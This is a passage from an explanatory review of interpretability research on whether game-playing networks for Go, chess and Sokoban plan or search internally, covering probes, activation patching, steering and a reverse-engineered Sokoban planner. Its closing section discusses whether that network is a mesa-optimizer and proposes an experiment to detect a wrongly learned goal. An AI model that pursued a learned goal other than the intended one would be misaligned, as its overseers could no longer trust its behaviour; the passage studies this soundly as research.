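But counting and planning are hard to separate in Go. Wu pointed out in response to Du's study that expert players mostly count the moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group, including preparatory moves, rather than literal liberties. That count summarizes a future fight without playing it out. If a network has learned a similar count, it can appear to foresee a capture many moves away when it is only counting. The attacks show that judging distant consequences well is weak evidence that a Go network looks ahead, though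 they don't show whether it does.

### Why few researchers have followed

Little work has extended Du's, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced a mechanism inside a Go network. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) removed stones from the board to find which combinations affect the network's estimate of who will win. This method shows how the output depends on the position, but not how the layers compute it. Researchers have since favoured chess, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes as an ideal domain for studying internal reasoning.

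The reasons can only be inferred. The number of parameters can't be the main one, because the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has more than twice as many as Leela Zero. But a Go board has 361 points to chess's 64, and Leela Zero has 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. By comparison, according to Du, the largest circuit traced in a language model at the time came from a network with 156 components at the level of detail studied.

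The need for specialist knowledge is probably another obstacle. A colleague had to teach Du the game, and much of Wu's advice was about which concepts matter to Go players. It may also be harder to find Go positions with answers that researchers can trust. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) could help, because it uses programs to find exact solutions to problems about whether a group survives. Researchers could check a network's answers against these solutions.

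## Chess: evidence that a network looks ahead

Haoxing Du found a channel in Leela Zero that responds to a distant stone, but found no representation of the moves that lead there. Researchers studying a chess network did find representations of later moves, and showed that the network's choice of move depends on them.

An earlier paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), tested whether AlphaZero's network represents the concepts that human players use, rather than whether it looks ahead. AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself. The paper defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts were as simple as whether a player still has both bishops, while others, such as king safety, came from the hand-written formula that the chess program Stockfish used to evaluate positions. The team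 trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and many points in training, and could read many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board. Early in training, the pieces left on the board mostly explained AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. King safety and mobility became important only later.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for chess concepts that people did not already have and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

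McGrath and colleagues pointed out that their probes show only correlation. The concepts they probed for also describe the present position. A network can represent that a king is exposed without representing any move that would exploit it, so these results do not establish whether the network looks ahead.

### One pass and no search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through lines of play. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and studied the network alone. The network takes a position, passes it once through 15 layers and produces a probability for each legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside those layers. Like most strong Go networks, it learned to predict the results of a search, which an earlier version of Leela had run. On Lichess, a bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search earned ratings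 above 2600, far higher than those of most amateurs.

The network keeps 768 activations for each square, and 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent a future move at the squares where that move starts and ends. *Chessformer* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in another network that handles each square separately. Many of that network's features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and they are most active on the squares involved.

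### A knight on g6

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network's preference for the knight move depends on information stored at h4, where the rook will land two moves later, that is evidence of look-ahead.

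Good rules of thumb can solve many chess puzzles without look-ahead. To remove the easy ones, the team ran a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, on 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded every puzzle in which the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves. They also required the large network to give each of those moves at least 50%. The small network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because a network can hardly represent the third move if the second is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, remained.

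Activation patching required an altered version of each puzzle. A program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a knight to an empty square. It kept changes that made the large network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network's probability for it, then chose the one that affected the small network least. Such a change should have little effect on simple heuristics.

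In the g6 puzzle, the altered position differed from the original only on h6. The researchers ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. In early layers, replacing h6 did the most damage, as expected. Replacing g6 mattered most in the last layers, where the network takes the score of the knight's move from that square, and replacing h4 mattered most in the middle layers.

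The same pattern held across the whole set. The researchers measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the winning move,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the move's probability. In layer 10, replacing the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. As a comparison, they set aside that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square. In each puzzle they then took whichever of the other 61 did the most damage. Even those worst cases averaged only 0.55, which turns 50% into 37%.

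The square of the opponent's reply did not stand out in this way. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the reply may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best defence does not make the first move look worse.

### How the information gets back to the first move

If h4 holds information about the rook's move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. The team patched one attention head at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359. In each chess position, a head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that set how much information passes between the two squares. Setting just one of L12H12's weights to zero, the one that connects the third move's landing square to the first move's, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.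 Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

That one connection probably wouldn't matter so much if the network ignored the later move. But the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so either the information often takes other routes or the network chooses the move some other way.

Other heads seem to help represent what a piece could do from its future square. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. A rook head, for example, could bring information about a rook on h4 to the squares it would attack from there. In puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the type of piece that made that move from carrying information out of its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had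 little effect.

They also built a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the activations $h_{t_1}$ at the first move's landing square and compares them with the activations $h_y$ at every square $y$ to predict where the third move will land:

$$P(y) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network. That baseline is rather weak, because a probe given a clear description of the board and the first move might do much better than 15% by computing the rest itself.

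A very different model also provides some behavioural evidence of look-ahead. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to take a picture of a chessboard and mark the next move of a puzzle's solution on it. The model found the right move in 56% of new puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked in 19%. When the researchers changed one piece so that a different move became best, the model found the new move 40% of the time, compared with 7% for copying. The model is doing more than recalling similar positions, but good heuristics could also produce these results, so the causal evidence for look-ahead in chess still comes from Leela.

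### Mostly sacrifices

Filtering out easy puzzles also raised the share in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player typically offers a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. The share probably rose because sacrifices are especially hard for the small network.

Jenner and colleagues therefore reported results for the two groups separately. The effects were generally much stronger in puzzles where the squares coincide. Where the squares differ, most results followed the same pattern but more weakly. L12H12 was an exception. Its single connection mattered less in those puzzles than the other 4,095 together, so the head may have a different function there. The averages for the full set mainly describe how the network handles sacrifices.

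Cruz took this further by sorting puzzles according to where each move lands. Each puzzle's code has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The g6 puzzle is coded 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on a different one.

| Code | Where the moves land | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
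| 111 | All three on one square | Two heads in layer 11 |
| 122 | The third move lands on the reply's square | None stands out |
| 123 | Three different squares | None stands out |

Head L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in other lines.

### Further along the line

Cruz also extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The effect of the fifth move's square depended heavily on the type of puzzle. It was strong in 11223 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles.

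The codes suggest why. In an 11223 puzzle, moves three to five repeat the pattern of the g6 sacrifice, in which the player moves to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the player then moves to a different one. L12H12 responds to this pattern at different points in the line, and when the pattern occurs twice, it often carries information from the later occurrence. The network seems able to reuse one mechanism at different depths, though Cruz lists some types of puzzle that don't fit.

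The evidence is weaker for the seventh move. In about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, probes could identify that move's square only slightly better than they could in an untrained network, and patching the square had a small effect. "Seven moves ahead" therefore fairly describes the furthest trace that Cruz could detect, but not how far the network reliably looks.

The role of the opponent's replies is unclear. Probes can predict the squares of these replies quite accurately, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where the reply has a square of its own. A program that worked through a line one move at a time would need the replies. The network may use them in a form that patching one square at a time can't detect. Or it may have learned which of the player's own moves go together, without working through the replies between them.

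Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This matters less for the narrow claim that the network looks ahead. If a familiar arrangement of pieces leads the network to represent the rook's move to h4, and this representation raises the probability of the knight's move to g6, then the network is using information about a future move, even if pattern matching produced that information.

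The distinction matters more for unfamiliar tactics. A general procedure for working out consequences should handle them, while a collection of learned patterns should fail on some. Cruz built simple positions by hand in which either of two first moves forces mate in two, a situation absent from all four million Lichess puzzles. The network sometimes chose neither move. It is unclear how unfamiliar these positions were, because Lichess only accepts puzzles with a single winning move and similar positions could have come up in Leela's training games. Even so, missing a simple mate in two fits a collection of learned patterns better than a general procedure.

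### One line or several

Search requires considering alternatives as well as following one promising line. To test whether the network does this, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Both moves had to have a clear continuation, and the player's moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded lines ending in checkmate. About 600 of the four million puzzles qualified.

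Replacing the square of either line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines during the same pass.

It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A's more probable, even if the two computations don't interact before the final output. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information within each line separately. The effects were also fairly small, and some types of puzzle had only a few dozen examples.

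In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and replaced its layers with approximations built from sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they collected the set of 100 features that most influenced it. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets, and the figure was under 2% in positions where the network strongly favoured one move. Switching off a feature in one set also affected other features in that set much more than features in the other.

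BT4 therefore evaluates candidate moves in parallel and mostly separately. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of the network's design, because it computes each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. Their measurements also compare only first moves, not the lines that follow, although in one example they did find look-ahead like that in the older network.

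The case for search is therefore incomplete. The network represents moves from more than one line, and its output favours one of them, but any network that assigns probabilities to moves favours some over others. None of these studies found a representation of how good the position at the end of each line would be, or a step that compares these evaluations. Each promising continuation may simply add to the score of its own first move.

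### Solutions that disappear

The look-ahead experiments used puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek applied the same tests to puzzles it gets wrong.

They first looked at which move the network would play if it stopped early. As Du had done with Leela Zero, they applied the final stage to the activations of earlier layers to get a series of weaker players. In a tournament, the ratings were 993 for layer 5, 1082 for layer 10, 1670 for the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, a middle layer favoured checks, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

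In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first at an earlier stage but later falls below another move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They used Jenner's filters to collect 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves under the same filters. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution once the correct first move had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions end in checkmate.

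A weak layer could find some of these solutions by luck. More than three quarters of the forgotten moves are checks, a similar share are captures, and earlier layers favour aggressive moves. But in 63% of the puzzles, the solution was still the top-ranked move after the last attention step, with only one processing step left.

The look-ahead tests also gave similar results to before. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The most direct test used puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the solution ranked first at the second-to-last layer. In 30% of them, cutting the single L12H12 connection meant the solution no longer ranked first. In those cases, the network found the solution at least partly through look-ahead and then played a different move. In the other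 70%, it might have used other connections, or heuristics might have been enough.

### A preference for safety

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to favor safe play.

They measured this preference using Stockfish's hand-written terms, which McGrath's team had used as probe targets. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated how much its choice of moves would change a property $c$ of the position, such as the safety of the player's own king:

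$$\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much that move changes the property. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The team then found the direction in activation space that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the network in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

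However, with the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It is hard to argue that the network had found those solutions and then suppressed them. Steering probably works partly by making the network bolder, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety affects these decisions, but it may overstate how often that preference made the network drop the solution.

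Lin and colleagues describe a related case in BT4. White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move only a 29% probability, behind a pawn capture at 36%. When the researchers switched off a feature that registers White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is one position chosen as a case study, but it shows that the problem can arise even when the win takes only one move.

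Leela's developers never trained it specifically to solve puzzles, but its training on search results probably doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its effort on the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer. More likely, the network learned to play safe in ordinary positions, where this usually works, and does the same in rare positions where it doesn't. The final layer drops many correct puzzle solutions, but it also raises the network's rating by about 600 points.

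It is risky to predict what a network will do from a mechanism inside it, because in a forgotten puzzle the network looks ahead to the solution but plays a different move. The move alone is also misleading, since it suggests that the network never found the solution.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained BT4 further to try to improve its play without search. When the original network missed the solution to a position, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. This fits the idea that the network often finds a solution and then demotes it, although a move can also rank second without ever having ranked first. A copy trained only on puzzles gained the most puzzle accuracy of any version they tested, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

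## Sokoban: a planning algorithm partly reverse-engineered

The chess experiments found representations of later moves inside a network, but no step that compares the outcomes of two lines of play. Researchers working on Sokoban have got further, partly because their network is much smaller than the chess network. They can trace in its weights how the network starts a plan, extends it, backtracks from a dead end and replaces one plan with a competing one. They have not agreed whether this counts as search.

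### Pushes that nobody can undo

In the Sokoban levels researchers use, the player moves up, down, left or right on an 8 by 8 grid of floor and walls. The goal is to get four boxes onto four targets, in any pairing. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once.

A box that touches a long wall can therefore only slide along it. If there is no target along that wall, the level is lost, though the player can keep moving. Boxes can also block each other. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network moves one box a square to the right and then, while pushing a second toward its target, permanently blocks a third. A rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" fails on levels like this. The player has to work out where later boxes need to go before pushing the first one.

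In training, the network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point when a box leaves a target and 0.1 for every step.

### Three layers, three times a step

Guez and colleagues' 2019 network design is called DRC, short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, and "Conv" means that each square exchanges information with its neighbours, as in the Go networks. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board.

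Before every move, the network runs all three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through the three layers is called a "tick". The activations carry over to the next move, so the network can continue its earlier computation. Information mostly travels one square per layer, but a shortcut also sends a summary of each channel to every square. A final stage turns the activations into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

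Guez and colleagues argued that this network plans, based on its behaviour. It learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when they showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. It also rivalled MuZero, a DeepMind agent that runs an explicit search. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, the 2019 paper never precisely defined planning inside the network.

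In their replication, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. The 4.7% gain from six waiting steps comes from the medium levels, and the benefit shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. Waiting helps most on levels with long solutions. The network solves some levels only if it waits. When it doesn't wait on these levels, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it acts greedily before its plan is ready.

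*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that the benefit of extra time appears early in training and then slowly fades, but only on easier levels. Perhaps the network gets better at recognizing when an easier level needs more time.

None of this rules out heuristics, which can also improve with extra computation, like the rule that blocks off dead ends in a maze.

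### An arrow for every square

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan by asking what the network represents about each square. They tested two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the way the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The board alone doesn't determine these labels, because they depend on what the network does later. If a box will move right across a square twelve moves from now, that square's label is "right" until the box has gone, and then changes to match whatever happens there next.

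The team's linear probes predicted both labels far more accurately from the network's activations at a single square than from the raw board. Giving the probes a 3 by 3 patch of squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes, so the network seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square. The raw board is a fairly weak baseline, though, because even a 3 by 3 patch contains no information about a target six squares away.

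When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths formed tick by tick. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In one example, the arrows first followed a direct route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to.

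They concluded that the network runs something like a parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends is a standard way to save effort, because two short searches that meet in the middle usually examine fewer positions than one long search. The arrows also became steadily more accurate over five waiting steps, or 15 extra ticks. But a route can change without the network comparing alternatives.

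The interventions are more convincing. The team built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route, and they tried to make it take the long one. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors, they added "never" on squares along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. This worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, in levels with two routes for the player, and 56% to 81% of the time in levels with two routes for a box. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the long route itself, as a planner would if it had to start from a different first step.

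Random directions of similar size also rerouted the player about 30% of the time, with very large variation, so merely disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. The team also designed the levels by hand, and they were simple.

Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read its plans, the more extra levels it solved by waiting. Both may have increased simply because the whole network was improving.

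### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the same two concepts and tested them on the hardest standard levels, where greedy play fails. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is far longer than the lines in the chess studies, though Sokoban has no opponent to disrupt the plan.

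Their edits were also more careful. With $p$ as the probe's direction and $\alpha$ as the score they wanted the probe to give, they changed the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

This moves the activations just far enough for the probe's score to reach $\alpha$, and leaves them unchanged if the score has already reached it. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

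On average, these edits sent the box in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures seemed to occur where the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it later had to leave. The team therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%.

The higher figure only weakly supports that explanation. Three independent attempts that each work 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success 87% of the time, even if the failures had nothing to do with ruined levels. The average is a better measure of how much control the probe gives. It is still far above the 7% for the probe that reads the player's movements, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

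When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually dropped the inferior plan they had imposed and formed a better one. They suspect their edits were often incomplete, changing one square but leaving contradictory information on the others.

### Walking in circles

The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step loses it 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the player does this at the start, but goes almost directly to the solution if the network has time to compute before the first move.

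Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Making the network wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. In another test, when the network was about to walk a circle, they made it stand still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for at least the next 30 steps. The network therefore benefits mainly from the extra time, and rarely from the walking itself.

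They also trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, standing still replaced more of the walking, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

Plans also improve faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, with the probe's F1 score rising by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. This is weaker evidence because the plans are worse when a circle begins (51 compared with 68) and have more room to improve.

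Pacing makes sense given the rewards. The network would lose 0.6 points per level if it always waited six steps, and it already solves more than 99% of ordinary levels, so waiting is worthwhile only on the levels that need it. But the network may not represent that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect pacing scored only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes. Training may have favoured harmless moves whenever the plan is unfinished, which would produce pacing without a separate decision to think for longer.

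### A network with no memory

For comparison, the same team trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that carries no memory from one move to the next. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the recurrent network, but solved only 59.4% of the medium levels.

A probe for box directions scored 84.5 on the ResNet, nearly as high as on the recurrent network, and could predict moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the ResNet's probe used medium levels and the recurrent network's used hard ones. The plan takes shape over the ResNet's early and middle layers. It doesn't improve from one move to the next, and the ResNet can't benefit from waiting or pacing.

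A recurrent network with a single layer that runs once per move shows the reverse pattern. Its probe scored only 72.3 and was worse at predicting distant moves, but the network's plans improved with waiting, and it did pace. So a network can represent a long plan without being recurrent, but it needs some memory to keep working on that plan between moves. The evidence for the ResNet is weaker, because Taufeeque and colleagues report probe scores for it but no interventions. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, and in a recurrent network that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

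### Two equally good routes

Probes can show that a plan exists but not how the network builds it, so the FAR.AI team examined the weights. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of what became "Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels", explains the process with a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down.

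The network stores both routes in "path channels". For example, strong activity in a "down" channel at a square means that a box there will move down.

The first part of the network, which processes the picture of the board, starts short path segments at the box and the target. By the second tick, traces of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box's square.

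Next, the network's kernels extend the pieces of path. A kernel is a small table of weights that determines how a channel's activity at one square depends on activity at the squares around it. Some kernels extend a path forward in a straight line, so activity in a "down" channel spreads to the square below. Others work backward from the target and spread the activity to the square above. A third kind makes turns by linking "down" on one square to "right" on the next. The weights for turns are much smaller than those for straight lines, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. Growth stops at a target or an obstacle.

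These kernels encode that a box pushed down ends up one square lower. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a transition model (a model of how actions change the state), which the network learned in training.

Finally, the channels for different directions compete at each square. Each channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others, so a small lead quickly grows. Neither route is better in this level, but the weight with which "down" strengthens itself happens to be slightly larger than the one for "right". By the end of the second step, "down" dominates at the box's square, and the other route fades. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

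### What happens at a wall

The network also has to abandon routes that don't work. The researchers simplified the update of each channel to

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

where $h$ is the channel's activity, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\odot$ means multiplying square by square. The network computes $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the picture and from nearby activity. Because $j$ is always between 0 and 1, it works like a valve, and an active "right" channel can keep a "down" channel quiet by closing it. But $o$ can be negative, and at walls it often is, which makes the channel's activity negative too. (The formula replaces part of the network's memory with an average, which lowers performance by about 21%.)

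The same kernels that extend a path also spread negative activity along it. In one large level, a path grows backward from the target, goes straight at a junction, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall. Negative activity spreads from there back along the path to the junction and weakens the direction the path had taken. A new path then grows in the other direction and eventually meets the one growing from the box.

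To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the second wall positive. The network no longer backed up, and its planned route went straight through the wall. They tried the same edit across 512 levels, at many places where a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the weakening 85% of the time in channels for distant moves but only 49% of the time in channels for imminent ones. They think negative activity has other uses in the channels for imminent moves, such as settling the competition between directions.

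### From a path to a move

The network has separate short-term channels, for moves in roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead, because two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the direction of the first crossing, and a long-term channel stores the second without competing with it. Once the first box has passed, the valve opens and the stored direction moves into the short-term channel.

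Other channels turn the boxes' routes into a route for the player. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so a "player down" channel copies the "box down" channel shifted up by one square. A few channels then pick out the next move at the player's current square and spread it across the board for the final stage to use. As the player moves, the new picture of the board erases the part of the plan the player has just carried out.

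| Channels | Number | Edits that changed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combinations of several directions | 29 | not listed |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, boxes and player | 8 | not listed |
| No label | 21 | not listed |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. If they hold the plan, erasing their memory should do much more damage than erasing that of the other 37. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each set's activations with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, so that the channels still worked but kept nothing from earlier steps. Doing this to the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the others cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the team repeated the test on a random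 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network can play on boards larger than those in training if a small probe replaces its final stage, but it fails on simple zigzag levels bigger than 15 by 15. They saw that activity fades as a path gets longer, so a long path dies out before it connects. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could trap the plan in a loop. Such a simple change probably would not have worked if their explanation of how paths grow were badly wrong.

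Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and kernels that extend the paths, and most of them clearly showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, that competition was present after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

### What the explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues are inconsistent about the 21 unlabelled channels. In their list of channels, they describe these as not very useful, but in the preprint they write that the channels sometimes matter and seem to play a part on harder levels. They suspect that these channels hold heuristics that influence the plan by strengthening or weakening particular paths. Sometimes a tiny change to an obstacle or to the player's position makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

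They also can't explain what determines when the network moves each box. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The path channels show each box's route but not how the network computes this order.

This is a serious gap, because much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from the order of pushes. Finding a route for one box is similar to solving a maze. It is harder to keep the moves of one box from ruining the route of another, and according to the preprint, the network considers each box separately. The best-understood part of the network therefore solves the easier problem. The network must have some way of avoiding conflicts between boxes, since it solves most medium levels, but it may rely heavily on heuristics that nobody has yet explained.

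### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that the network searches. They had not found several plans represented at once, or a value for each plan. The number of waiting steps a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

The later study answers the first objection, because in the level with two routes the network represents both at once. The 2024 probes were badly suited to finding this because they were trained to predict what the network would do, so any trace of a rejected route counted as an error.

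It partly answers the second. In 2024, the team trained a probe to predict the network's estimate of future reward and checked whether it gave different values to different plans. That estimate now seems to be little more than a count of the active squares in the path channels. The strength of the activity along each route determines which one the network takes, and the earlier probe did not measure that.

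The later account suggests why the numbers didn't match for A*. A* examines positions one at a time, while this network extends many paths at once. The time the network needs should therefore depend more on how far the paths must grow and how often they must back up than on how many positions there are.

For a single box, the network roughly meets the team's 2024 definition of search, because it produces several partial plans and selects one. Its evaluation of those plans is limited, since activity along a path shows whether the path has reached a target or hit a wall, but not how good the result would be. To test this, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route because the activity along it was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares left and the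 shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

The network also never represents the whole board as it would look after a series of pushes, whereas a conventional search program would do so for every position it considers. Bush and colleagues were therefore right that the network finds routes by growing paths from both ends in parallel. Whether the network also searches over the order of pushes is still unknown.

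### A concrete mesa-optimizer?

The preprint and the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 describe these findings differently. The preprint's title contains "learned search" and "value function", and its abstract compares the network's mechanisms to classic bidirectional search. The published title contains neither phrase. In the published abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of" a transition model, and don't mention a value function.

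The published paper makes its strongest claim in the discussion, where Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows conclusively that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The wording is a little looser in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. There, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say that it has "sort of a value function".

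That qualification matters because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective as well as search. In this network, the closest thing to an objective is the activity that starts at targets and spreads along paths. It favours routes that bring a box to a target, and the researchers have identified the weights responsible. But it doesn't score a plan for the whole level, it omits the penalty for each step, and the way it breaks ties depends on accidents of training.

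Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer is not settled, because the answer depends on the definition. If a learned process that generates routes and picks those that reach a target qualifies, the network is probably the best-understood mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. But nobody has found a separate objective against which the network scores complete plans, which a stricter definition would require.

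Even a network that fits the looser label may not reveal much about more capable systems. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about an earlier FAR.AI project, calls its maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. But the post adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network does much more, but its path channels are also built for one kind of goal.

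The goal is also harmless, because the network still puts boxes on targets. A more revealing experiment would combine Sokoban with the cheese maze by training the network on levels where every target sits beside another object, then moving the two apart. If the network had learned the wrong goal, its backward paths should start from the other object, and researchers could see this in the path channels before the player pushed a box.

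## Which methods and findings carried over to language models

Controlling a cartoon mouse or understanding how a network plays Othello has little practical value in itself. These networks are useful as model organisms only if the methods used on them also work on larger systems, or the findings also hold there. Steering vectors are the clearest example of a method that researchers took from a game network to a language model.

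### From cheese to weddings

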